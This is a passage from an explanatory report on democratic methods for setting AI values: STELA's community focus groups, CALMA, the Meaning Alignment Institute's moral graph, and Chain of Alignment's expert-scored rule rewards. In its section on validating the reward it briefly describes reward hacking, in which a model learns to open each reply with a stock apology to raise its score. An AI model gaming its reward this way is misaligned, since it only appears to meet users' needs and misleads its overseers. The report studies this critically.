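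Participants had been promised in their instructions a part in "the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". They decided most of the content of the research model's rules, within the limits set by moderation and the 95-idea cutoff. But for the product that people use, Anthropic chose which of their 75 principles to adopt and was not obliged to adopt any, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

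## STELA: focus groups with communities exposed to harm

Collective Constitutional AI used a quota sample that tried to mirror the population on some traits. A sample that mirrors the population has few members of any small community, so a rule that matters a great deal to them needs votes from many people who have never faced the problem.

Between December 2022 and March 2023, Google DeepMind held focus groups (small moderated discussions) with Americans from four historically marginalised groups for a project called STELA (SocioTEchnical Language agent Alignment). Researchers turned the discussions into 38 rules for a chatbot. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) argue in *STELA* that new technologies such as facial recognition often harm marginalised people disproportionately, and that developers rarely involve them in decisions about large AI systems.

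Some evidence suggests that outsiders judge the toxicity of a remark differently from the people it targets. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings by members of targeted groups with ratings by non-members. Outsiders rated content aimed at Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but they rated content aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A panel with few members of a group may therefore miss some harms and exaggerate others.

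### The four stages

The researchers first asked outside experts, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, to list themes and examples of toxic language about each group. One theme was the suggestion that Latinos in the United States are there illegally. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, then wrote both sides of conversations in which a user steers a chatbot into such a remark. In most prompts, the researchers asked for veiled or well-meaning versions because they wanted borderline cases that people would disagree about. They read hundreds of conversations per theme and chose six to ten for each session, sometimes toning down the wording or combining two into one.

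In the second stage, a purposive sample of 44 people (12 women, 9 Latinos, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians) rated and discussed the conversations. Each community had two 90-minute video sessions, each with a different group of four to six people. Before the session, participants spent about half an hour rating how appropriate the chatbot's replies were on a seven-point scale and writing down their reasons. A professional moderator who knew about language models then asked them to explain their ratings and respond to one another. After discussing each conversation, they rated it again, anonymously. At each community's first session, the moderator also asked what themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers to choose conversations for the second. Participants received $150 each.

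The third stage was qualitative coding. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* (Busetto, Wick and Gumbinger, 2020) describes coding as marking passages of a transcript with short labels so that they can be sorted and compared. Two STELA researchers separately picked out comments that a reply was appropriate or inappropriate, suggestions for a better reply, and remarks about the session itself. They wrote provisional rules from the complaints and suggestions. For example, one participant's comment that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. The researchers then compared their lists, kept any rule that either of them had found, and merged similar rules from different sessions.

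Finally, four experts in qualitative research and identity-based harm each checked whether the rules for their assigned community were clear and faithful to what participants had said. Another review covered safety practice, law and human rights, but the researchers left its suggestions out of the published rules because that review had not been designed to defer to the participants.

### From a scholarship question to a rule

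One conversation in the Southeast Asian sessions shows what coding keeps and loses. A user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a computer science PhD at Berkeley, and the chatbot says they are probably eligible. When the user mentions having worked as a software engineer for five years, the chatbot replies that they no longer count as underprivileged and so are not eligible.

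One participant would have preferred the chatbot to admit it could not judge this and refer the user to someone who could. Another worried that such an answer could discourage someone from higher education, since cost can be a big obstacle. Bergman and colleagues present the first comment as an example of a wider objection to chatbots that are too certain or make assumptions about the user. The Southeast Asian sessions produced a provisional rule against assuming the user's preferences, and the Latino and women's sessions produced very similar ones. The researchers merged the three into a rule that the chatbot "should not assume any qualities about the user", such as identity or intentions, unless the user has stated them.

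The merged rule covers the chatbot's assumption that someone was "no longer underprivileged", but it leaves out the worry about discouraging an applicant. A person or model applying the rule later would see a general warning about assumptions without learning why this one was serious.

### How the community rules differed from developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their 38 rules with three public rulesets: 57 rules for Anthropic's Claude, 23 for DeepMind's earlier chatbot Sparrow, and 11 for Meta's Llama 2. Two researchers sorted all the rules into ten categories and resolved their disagreements through discussion. Some rules fit more than one category, so the percentages below are shares of all the category labels in a ruleset.

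| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Considerate | 15.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Honest | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Formal | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Rights-respecting | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
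| Deferential | 11.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The developers' rules mostly covered what a chatbot must not say, while the community rules put more weight on fair, well-sourced and suitably uncertain answers. "Honest" here means not misleading people about what the chatbot is or can do, and "Factual" means getting the information right. Participants repeatedly complained that the chatbot gave no sources. Several also said that it should never sacrifice truth to be polite.

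Even where participants' rules were similar to developers' rules, participants added reasons. Both groups wanted chatbots to be careful with financial and other advice, for instance, but participants explained that bad advice can do more damage to people from minorities. Bergman and colleagues conjecture that people whose own experiences are often dismissed may especially want impartial answers.

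The size of the gap on impartiality depends on how the researchers defined their categories. They classed a community rule against prejudice towards racial or religious groups as "Impartial", but Claude's rules on equal treatment and freedom from discrimination as "Rights-respecting". A single category for fairness would narrow the gap between 21 per cent and zero.

The three developer rulesets are not fully independent either, because Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023), the source of the Claude rules, drew partly on Sparrow's. The comparison also covers an earlier generation of rulebooks, since Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) concentrates on considerations for the model to weigh. Still, the public's interest in impartiality is probably real, because Huang and colleagues found the same difference from Anthropic's rules with a much larger sample and a completely different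 method.

### What discussion adds to ratings

A low rating shows that someone dislikes a reply but not why. Asking people to point to the offending words doesn't fully solve this. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines online posts that some people labelled hateful and others merely offensive, along with the words each person highlighted to justify their label. Some people highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. On average, the highlights of people who disagreed about the label overlapped about as much as those of people who agreed.

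The STELA discussions brought out reasons that a score would not have recorded. In one conversation, the chatbot said that African Americans have less access to computers and the internet for socio-economic reasons. A participant called this "partly correct" but said it ignored states that "don't provide the same services to black schools". On a seven-point scale, this response might have been just a middling score. In a Latino session, a participant pointed out that it would be strange for a chatbot to bring up gun violence when answering a general question about the United States. The participant was objecting to a double standard between cultures, which people can't detect by rating one reply at a time.

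Discussion can also suppress views. Kitzinger (1995), in *Qualitative Research*, describes a focus group in a care home where some residents interrupted criticism of the staff with cries of "you can't complain". She also found that bolder members can make it easier for shy ones to talk about stigmatised experiences. STELA's private ratings before and after the discussion were a sensible precaution against suppressed views. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) likewise collected individual judgements of AI-generated stories from members of five African communities, then used focus groups to explore why people had agreed or disagreed.

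However, the STELA article reports no figures for how the discussion changed people's ratings. Even with those figures, it would be hard to tell who was persuaded and who went along with the group.

### How the samples and the coding steer the rules

Participants reacted to chatbot conversations that the researchers had selected, rather than talking to the chatbot themselves. Every conversation involved harmful speech about the participants' own group, with the most toxic examples removed. The researchers reasonably wanted to avoid exposing people to needless abuse or spending 90 minutes on obvious cases. But people who see no crude insults have little reason to ask for a rule against them, so the low share of harmlessness rules may partly reflect this selection. The conversations were also not designed to raise the issue of AI systems seeking power, so the lack of rules about it is not evidence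 that participants were unconcerned.

The researchers also influenced the rules through coding. They wrote rules based on complaints and suggestions for improvement, but not on comments that a reply was appropriate, so the rulebook contains less about what the chatbot should keep doing. One participant's remark could become a rule if one researcher noted it. Busetto and colleagues list co-coding, where two people code the same material, and member-checking, where participants check the researchers' account, as ways to improve qualitative research. STELA used co-coding, but experts checked the rules instead of participants. The experts could catch a misread quotation, but only the participants could say whether they wanted their remarks to become general rules.

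*Decentralising LLM Alignment* similarly criticises STELA for producing rules for chatbots in general without asking where people would use them. It cites the rule that a chatbot "should not pretend to know the user personally", which is sensible for a customer-service bot but would spoil a video game in which a character greets the player as an old friend. It also faults the researchers for harmonising participants' input into a single set of principles, which leaves little room for conflicting views. It credits STELA with paying participants well and giving them room to debate, but classes the project as consultation because the participants had no power over the final model.

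Bergman and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the process as not fully deliberative, because participants did not have to reach a consensus, and not fully participatory, because participants did not propose the rules. STELA also stopped before the training stage, and they say it remains to be seen whether community rules reduce harm better than developers' rules do. As with the Public constitution, someone would also have to decide which rules take precedence.

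### What 44 people can show

Focus groups are much better at finding views than at measuring how common they are. If one in ten members of a community hold a view, a random sample of 12 members has a 28 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it. If the view is equally common in all four communities, a random sample of 44 people has only about a 1 per cent chance of missing it. But hearing the view once does not show whether one in ten people hold it or nine in ten. The usual margins of error would be wide for such small groups (see "How participants, questions and discussion shape the resulting norms"), and they do not apply to STELA because its participants were not a random sample.

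The percentages in the STELA tables are also easy to misread. "Impartial" accounts for 21.3 per cent of the labels on the rules, but this doesn't measure how many participants cared about impartiality. Kitzinger advises against reporting percentages from focus groups, although she means percentages of participants.

Comparisons between the four communities are based on especially small numbers. Bergman and colleagues write that the African American sessions produced more rules on helpfulness than other groups, but in their table helpfulness accounts for 5 of 27 labels for African Americans and 8 of 30 for Southeast Asians. Coding one or two rules differently could change the order. *What about N?* reports that textbooks generally recommend two to five focus groups per category of participant, so STELA's two per community are at the bottom of the range.

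The STELA paper replies that the study aimed for depth, not statistical replicability. It says the exact views are likely to vary if others repeat the study, but suggests that other researchers can test the main concerns, especially those shared by several communities. This fits the usual purpose of focus groups. *Focus group method and methodology* (Parker and Tritter, 2006) quotes the methodologist Krueger's description of the aim as "not to generalize but to determine the range". The reply supports the finding that some people object to chatbots making assumptions about them, which came up in several communities. It gives much less support to comparing percentages, because depth does not make up for a small, selected set of conversations.

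### CALMA: letting participants choose what to judge

*CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises STELA for having communities judge conversations that researchers had curated along predefined themes. To give participants more control over the questions, its own process asks them to define the "axes" of alignment, the dimensions on which to judge a model, such as helpfulness. Where a model should fall on each axis is a separate question.

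CALMA has four steps. Participants first learn about the setting and practise labelling examples from an unrelated setting, so that the examples do not suggest answers. They then chat freely with the model, label the values they notice in its replies, and meet to agree on a list of axes with definitions and examples. Soni and colleagues tried this with 11 American students at MIT and 15 working professionals from India, using a chatbot that taught history to high-school students.

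The discussions helped to show where the groups used the same label for different concerns, which a count of labels would have recorded as agreement. Both groups wrote "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT students were more concerned with race and cultural framing. The MIT group ended with six axes, including cultural context and how readily the model acknowledges the limits of its knowledge. The Indian group ended with eleven, including whether the chatbot challenges a false premise in a question.

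Researchers still shaped the result. They chose the history tutor and arranged the labels on a visual map for the discussion. They also had to improve the training, because early participants wrote labels such as "summary" and "introduction", which describe a text's structure rather than its values. Only 6 of the MIT students and 12 of the Indian professionals joined the final discussions, and the Indian group lost time to technical problems. Soni and colleagues say the axes cannot be taken to represent either community's preferences. The pilot showed that people can define their own criteria with enough help, but did not test whether a model trained on those criteria would serve them better.

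## The moral graph: asking people which values are wiser

The rulebooks from Collective Constitutional AI and STELA do not settle which rule comes first when two conflict. In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group with a grant from OpenAI, tried to get that information from the public as well. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes its method, called Moral Graph Elicitation. Participants say what a chatbot should pay attention to in a particular situation, and then which of two such considerations is wiser there. Their answers form a moral graph, a network in which a developer can look up the value a model should follow in a given situation.

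### Values cards, contexts and links

Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define a value as a criterion that people use in making choices and that is not merely a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want a place that is open and suits an intimate conversation. Opening hours are a practical matter, but intimacy is part of what the person cherishes in the friendship, so only intimacy counts as a value.

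A values card records a value as a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. This is more specific than a word like "honesty", for which the paper gives three cards. One focuses on the strength of the evidence, another on how a listener might misunderstand, and the third on whether the words feel true to the speaker.

The method separates values from preferences and rules. Suppose a Christian girl asks a chatbot whether to have an abortion. One person may prefer replies that advise against it. Another may state a rule, such as "she should obey her religious leader." The value behind that rule might be helping her find people with more life experience who can give her perspective. People who reject the rule could also support that value.

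A context is a short phrase that picks out what matters morally in a situation, such as "When advising someone in distress". A language model writes these phrases based on the users' questions. Within a context, a "wiser than" link points from one card to another. Value B is wiser than value A if someone who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A in that context, because B clarifies what was important about A or balances it against other concerns.

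This is a stricter test than asking whether people like B more. For a question about a child's motivation, participants agreed that moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity was a gain in wisdom, since both aim at a sense of achievement. They saw no such gain between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, because both are important and neither makes the other unnecessary.

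### One participant's interview

Participants in the trial chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. One was the girl's question about abortion, another was from a parent whose ten-year-old spent all his time at the computer instead of doing his homework, and the third was about what weapons the January 6th rioters had used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked participants what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. When someone replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects, or ask for a personal story or a role model.

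The paper prints one interview in full. The participant began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion was murder. When asked for a personal experience, they recalled once thinking they were pregnant, and said they would have had an abortion because they were in college and more concerned about themselves. Looking back, they paid attention to how scared they had been, how others would feel, and their failure to consider the full outcome. They also said the Bible gives guidance when they don't know what to do.

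The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which said ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant approved it for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users. The participant objected again, then agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot ended the interview without changing the card.

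The chatbot's assurance was misleading. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial, describes the aim as a single model that works for Republicans, Democrats and people of different cultures. The participant therefore misunderstood how the developers would use the card when approving it.

After the interview, each participant read three short stories, written by GPT-4, about people who had moved from one value to another. In the story about motivation, the narrator had pushed themselves through routines, became absorbed in astronomy after a chat with a friend, and concluded that curiosity works better than force. The participant saw both cards and said whether the narrator had become wiser. Software linked the two values if most voters agreed. According to the earlier report, it dropped a link if a substantial minority thought the move went the wrong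 way, or if the answers were too scattered.

### From votes to a chosen value

For example, three invented cards could apply to the context "When advising someone in distress". "Quick referral" focuses on getting the user professional help, "Patient listening" on letting them explain, and "Trusted people" on finding someone they could confide in. The votes might come out as follows.

| Change described in the story | Wiser | Not wiser | Not sure | Link |
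|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick referral → Patient listening | 13 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Patient listening → Trusted people | 7 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Quick referral → Trusted people | 4 | 4 | 2 | No, too contested |

On a simple count of "wiser" votes, Patient listening wins by 13 to 11. Klingefjord and colleagues instead use PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages. It scores each card by the share of time that someone moving among the cards would spend on it. In the usual version, this person follows a link to a wiser card 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a card at random. From a card with no outgoing link, they always jump.

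Random jumps bring the wanderer to each card equally often. If r is that share, the scores are:

Quick referral = r

Patient listening = r + 0.85 × r = 1.85r

Trusted people = r + 0.85 × 1.85r ≈ 2.57r

The scores must add up to 1, so r is about 0.18. Quick referral scores 0.18, Patient listening 0.34 and Trusted people 0.47, which makes Trusted people the value for this context.

Trusted people wins because the support that Patient listening gained over Quick referral also counts toward it. The thirteen people who gave that support may never have considered Trusted people, and those who compared it directly with Quick referral split evenly. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* defends counting support this way with an example. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, it may be reasonable to count Alice as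 endorsing Carla's too. The post acknowledges a possible trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy, and suggests a setting for how far votes should carry along the links.

The argument for inherited votes is that they can bring out expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand. The researchers identified 60 abortion conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common card in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in about 13 of them (22 per cent). As the researchers counted more votes, the card rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a direct count. This is one card on one question, so it shows that the mechanism can work as intended but not how often it does.

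### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers recruited 500 people through the survey platform Prolific to match the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. After the software merged near-duplicates, the graph had 85 values and 100 links.

| Measure | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Arrived at a values card | 97% |
| Felt that the merged card represented them well | 95% |
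| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their value's place in the graph was fair | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about others' values | 70.3% |

These figures are high for such divisive questions. People whose first answers a language model rated as most ideological were no less likely to feel that their values expressed what they cared about. Republicans endorsed their values more strongly than Democrats did. The earlier report also found cases in which a Republican and a Democrat started from different values and both judged the same third value wiser.

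It is unclear what the 89 per cent figure for fairness measures, because descriptions of the question differ. According to the paper's main text, participants saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, then said whether their card's position was fair. An appendix reports that 89 per cent of people whose card had lost endorsed the winning card ahead of their own, which is a much bigger concession. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 89 per cent found both the process and the output fair. If the main text is right, participants judged the position of one card among three, not the whole graph.

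For comparison, the researchers ran two Polis consultations with 300 Americans each. One covered general chatbot rules, as in Collective Constitutional AI, and the other covered the abortion question. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every legitimacy question they compared. This suggests that people prefer being interviewed to voting on a list of statements, but it does not show that the interviews produced better guidance for a chatbot.

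The links are based on few votes. With three stories each, 500 participants could give at most 1,500 judgements, or an average of 15 for each of the 100 links. The graph also has few links for its size, since 85 cards make 3,570 possible pairs.

When participants selected wise values for their chosen question, they picked cards from other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. It may also mean that many cards are too general to be much help in a particular situation, although the software had already chosen cards close to each participant's own value.

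### How much the interviewer shapes the card

The "Religious Adherence" card lists "feelings of loyalty and blessing", but the participant had mentioned neither. It also leaves out the concern for how others would feel, which they had mentioned. This may be because the software merges duplicates. Before showing a new card, it looks for an existing one that seems to express the same value and, if it finds one, shows that instead. A participant may therefore be approving a card that came from somebody else's interview.

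Even a neutral interviewer can affect what people report. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. Others read a fixed set of considerations written by AI. Straight after the task, those who had talked to a chatbot scored 0.31 to 0.43 points higher than the readers on the questionnaire's scale for prioritizing personal interests over social ones. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task.

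Rahman and colleagues did not test values cards, and an interviewer that asks about personal history might have a different effect. But participants in the moral graph trial approved their cards during the conversation, when any such shift would be strongest. A simple check would be to ask them again a week later whether they still approve of their cards.

The researchers mainly reply that participants can edit a card until it satisfies them, and that nearly all of them endorse the result. They also argue that stories from someone's own life are harder to fake or borrow than slogans. That is plausible, but endorsement cannot fully answer the objection if the conversation has changed what people are willing to endorse. Edelman and colleagues raise a similar problem with specifications in ordinary text. After a long dialogue with an AI system, they write, it becomes hard to distinguish what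 users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. Their own interviews may have the same problem, since they are also dialogues with an AI system.

### What "wiser" can hide

Participants judge a story written to favour one of the two values. GPT-4 first identifies what the values have in common and what the new one clarifies, then writes a story that makes the change look like progress. A skilful writer could probably make the reverse change, from curiosity to discipline, sound wise too. Researchers could test this by showing each version to a random half of the participants. If most people in each half judged the change they read about to be wise, the votes would reflect the writing more than the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias from the model and suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' conversations.

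Disagreement can also disappear before anyone votes. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* explains that the interviewer should turn a "bad value" such as white supremacy into a motive that others can relate to, such as protecting one's community. Many people could support a card with that title while disagreeing about who belongs to the community and what it needs protection from. Similarly, the Christian participant's refusal to support other faiths was a real disagreement about what ChatGPT should do, but it does not appear on the card. Under the winning card in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with their faith and their conscience.

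Klingefjord and colleagues reply that many conflicts over values are illusory, because people repeat slogans that are not values or have different contexts in mind. They add that a third value can often balance two competing ones. Where a conflict remains, the method does not link the two values and leaves the choice to the model, which they say happened about 4 per cent of the time. That figure counts only disagreements that remained after the interviews and were between cards the software had paired, so it probably understates how much people disagreed.

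The researchers accept that some questions are about who wins and who loses, and suggest voting or separate personalised models for those. They expect such conflicts to appear in the graph as cycles, in which value A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. PageRank would then give all three values the same score. The trial produced one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its links when they combined the votes.

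### No trained model yet to judge it by

Klingefjord and colleagues describe how a developer could train a model on a moral graph. For each turn of a conversation, software would identify the context and look up its highest-scoring card. People or an AI grader would then rate possible replies by how well they attend to the items on the card, and the developer would train the model on the ratings. The applicable card can change during a conversation, for instance when someone asking for advice starts to panic.

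The trial stopped before this step. The earlier report warns that participants judged only the process, and that their satisfaction would probably fall once a graph had consequences some of them disliked. The paper adds that the best values for a person may not suit an AI system, for example in therapy. It also leaves open whether the interviews would work in countries with very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria or China.

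In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to train an open model, have crowd workers evaluate it and publish a paper. The final report on the grant gives no results. The Meaning Alignment Institute did release a model in 2024. *WiseLLama-8B* describes how its developers trained it on synthetic conversations in which a language model worked out what to attend to. The released model marks the values behind parts of its replies. The developers did not use the graph that the 500 Americans had built, and the description includes no evaluation.

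No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a model trained on a moral graph with one trained on a constitution. Edelman and colleagues call structured approaches to values, including their own, "still mostly theoretical". They say it is an open question whether such values can reliably guide an AI system in ways users would endorse.

In a later experiment, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how their adherence to other values changed. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the models' internal activity when they applied the values predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45. Values cards are more detailed than those descriptions, but they are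 still text, so the result suggests that a developer who trained a model on a winning card would have to measure what else changed directly rather than infer it from the card's wording.

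## Chain of Alignment: the public sets goals and experts write rules

For the moral graph, members of the public say what a chatbot should pay attention to when it replies. In *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), the public answers a narrower question about what should happen to the person using the chatbot. Experts then work out which replies are likely to bring that about and write the rules.

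### Two people who want the same thing

Suppose Ana and Ben both want a user in crisis to survive the night. Ana wants the chatbot to give a helpline number in its first reply because she thinks the user needs trained help quickly. Ben wants it to ask questions first because he thinks people close the chat when they are given just a phone number. They disagree about what works, and they may both be wrong. But if they vote on the rule "give a helpline number in the first reply", they will appear to have different values.

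Konya and colleagues call this "normative-empirical conflation", meaning that one answer mixes a judgement about what should happen with a prediction about what will. In an appendix, they define a person's support for a reply as the sum, over all their goals, of how much they want each goal multiplied by how much they expect the reply to change its chances. Suppose Ana and Ben both give survival a weight of 1, but she expects the helpline reply to raise the chance of survival by 5 percentage points and he expects it to lower it by 5. Their support is +0.05 and −0.05, which averages to zero, the same as if neither cared about survival. The researchers propose keeping the public's weights but replacing its predictions with the best ones available, which for now are those of experts.

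The method produces a list of objectives and a list of rules. The objectives describe outcomes to achieve or avoid, and values, such as compassion, that limit how the chatbot may pursue those outcomes. The rules, such as "Always immediately acknowledge the user's distress", describe behaviour that someone can check by reading a reply.

### How the public and the experts made the objectives

The trial covered three kinds of mental health conversation: requests for information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. For each kind, the researchers recruited about 600 Americans, in two rounds of about 300, and worked with seven mental health experts. Making the objectives took four steps.

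1. Generate. In an online text discussion, participants read about the topic, shared relevant experiences and wrote down good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. GPT-4 combined the most widely supported statements into draft objectives.
2. Refine. The experts revised the drafts in a video workshop of up to two hours.
3. Vote. A new group of participants voted on each objective, ranked the objectives and voted on the whole list.
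4. Ratify. The researchers kept objectives that had more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in the demographic group that liked them least.

In the first step, the researchers chose statements by max-min bridging agreement, which scores a statement by its level of agreement in the group that agrees least. If 90 per cent of Democrats, 80 per cent of independents and 55 per cent of Republicans agree with a statement, it scores 55 per cent (see "How selection rules and training objectives weigh disagreement"). The cutoff was about 50 per cent. Participants wrote more than 1,000 statements, and only about ten people voted on each, so software had to predict nearly all the votes behind these scores. The second-round vote was a useful check on those predictions and on any changes GPT-4 or the experts had made to the public's meaning. Konya and colleagues describe the ratification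 thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

Every final list had five to seven each of good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. Between 96 and 98 per cent of participants supported the list for their topic, with a margin of error of 2 points. Even in the least favourable demographic group, support was between 92 and 96 per cent. The samples matched the US population on age, gender and party, but participants were unusually keen on AI. Only 19 per cent were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52 per cent in a 2023 Pew survey.

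Konya and colleagues suspect that support was so high because people had to agree only on goals. They compare it with 76 per cent support for a mental-health policy from an earlier project, described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) by Konya, Schirch and colleagues. The figure matches that project's vote on one clause of a medical-advice policy. The clause told the chatbot to respond kindly in a crisis and suggest a counsellor or helpline. Different people voted on a different text, so the comparison cannot show that separating goals from rules raised support. A fairer test would randomly assign people to vote on either the goals or the rules for the same topic.

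### How experts scored the rules

The experts rated example replies, explained their ratings and suggested rules. GPT-4 drafted more rules from their explanations. After the researchers and experts merged and edited the drafts, each topic had 9 to 27 rules.

Several experts then judged whether each rule would help, hurt or make no difference to each objective. A rule's score on an objective is the share of experts who said "help" minus the share who said "hurt". If three of six experts expect a rule to help, one expects it to hurt and two expect no difference, the score is 3/6 − 1/6, or about 0.33. A rule's overall alignment is the average of its scores on all the objectives for its topic, and ranges from −1 to 1.

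The rules' alignment ranged from 0.13 to 0.65 and averaged 0.35. If no expert expected any harm, 0.35 would mean that experts saw a benefit in about a third of their judgements. That isn't necessarily a bad result, since a rule about citing sources need not also make the chatbot more compassionate. But the score measures how many experts expect a benefit, not how large a benefit they expect. It also doesn't distinguish disagreement from irrelevance, since a rule gets zero if half the experts consider it helpful and half harmful, or if they all consider it irrelevant.

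### Turning the rules into a reward

A rule-based reward scores a reply by checking it against specific written rules. Konya and colleagues build on the version that OpenAI researchers described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The OpenAI researchers wanted more control than human comparisons gave them. In one of their experiments, some annotators had preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. The researchers instead had a language model check each reply for simple features, such as an apology or judgemental language, and added the weighted results to the ordinary reward during training. The trained model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback.

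Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant stakeholders had already agreed on how the model should behave. *Chain of Alignment* tries to supply that missing step. A grader, GPT-4o, rates how well a reply follows each rule on a five-point scale from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The reward is the weighted average of these ratings:

reward = (f₁ × w₁ + f₂ × w₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here f is the grader's rating for a rule, and the weight w is the rule's alignment with the objectives. For example, suppose there are only two rules. The first is to acknowledge the user's distress and has a weight of 0.6. The second is to give advice detailed enough to act on and has a weight of 0.3. The grader rates two replies as follows.

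| Reply | Acknowledges distress (0.6) | Gives enough detail (0.3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm but vague | 1 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| Practical but flat | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The first reward is (1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3) / 0.9 = 0.50, and the second is (0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3) / 0.9 = 0.33. With equal weights, the practical reply would have the higher reward, 0.50 to 0.25, so the experts' scores can determine which reply a developer reinforces.

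The formula also lets a reply make up for breaking one rule by following others. A reply that fully follows eight of nine equally weighted rules and completely breaks the ninth still scores 7/9, or 0.78, even if the ninth rule protects the user's life. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the formula treats rules as independent and suggest learning how they interact from a larger set of rated replies.

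### What the trial validated

To test the reward, mental health experts rated how well 65 chatbot replies served the objectives. The reward's correlation with their average ratings was 0.841, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. With so few replies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.90. Given one reply that the experts rated positively and one they rated negatively, the reward would score the positive one higher about 96 per cent of the time.

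These results validate a scoring method, but they do not show that a chatbot trained on the reward would behave better, because the researchers did not train one. A score that works on ordinary replies can fail once a model has learned to maximise it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this kind of reward hacking as overfitting to a brittle set of written criteria. For example, a model might open every reply with "I'm so sorry you're going through this" and learn little else about compassion.

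The trial also did not follow users. An objective such as "The user avoids impulsive actions" concerns what someone does after reading a reply, but the experts could rate only the text. The correlation therefore shows that the reward matches experts' expectations, which might be wrong.

The weights linking the rules to the objectives contributed very little. When the researchers weighted every rule equally, the correlation fell only to 0.833, a difference too small to be meaningful with 65 replies. Rules with higher alignment were only slightly better at tracking the experts' ratings of replies (an average correlation of 0.23), and almost no better in high-risk conversations (0.006). The rules as a whole gave a good score, but the trial offers little evidence that the experts could tell which rules mattered most in a crisis.

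### Does near-unanimous support settle anything?

The objectives may have won 96 per cent support because, like many principles in the Public constitution, they are too general for many people to oppose. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* raises a doubt about agreement with abstract principles that also applies to these objectives. That paper cites a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Political scientists call such answers "non-attitudes". Konya and colleagues accept that support is an imperfect measure of what people want, and suggest asking people how much of their own time they would give to an objective.

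Agreement on goals is still useful, since it would have shown Ana and Ben that they were arguing about evidence. It helps less when two goals conflict, for instance when the reply that most reassures a user also makes them less likely to seek treatment. Participants ranked the goals, which could have helped, but the reward doesn't use their ranking. It averages each rule's alignment equally over all the goals, so the one ranked first counts no more than the one ranked last.

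### Experts also make value judgements

The division of labour assumes that experts only predict which rules will meet the public's goals. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt this. After a joint training session, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to mental-health prompts. Their agreement was poor on all eight criteria, with reliability between 0.09 and 0.30, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Replies about suicidal thoughts were among the most disputed.

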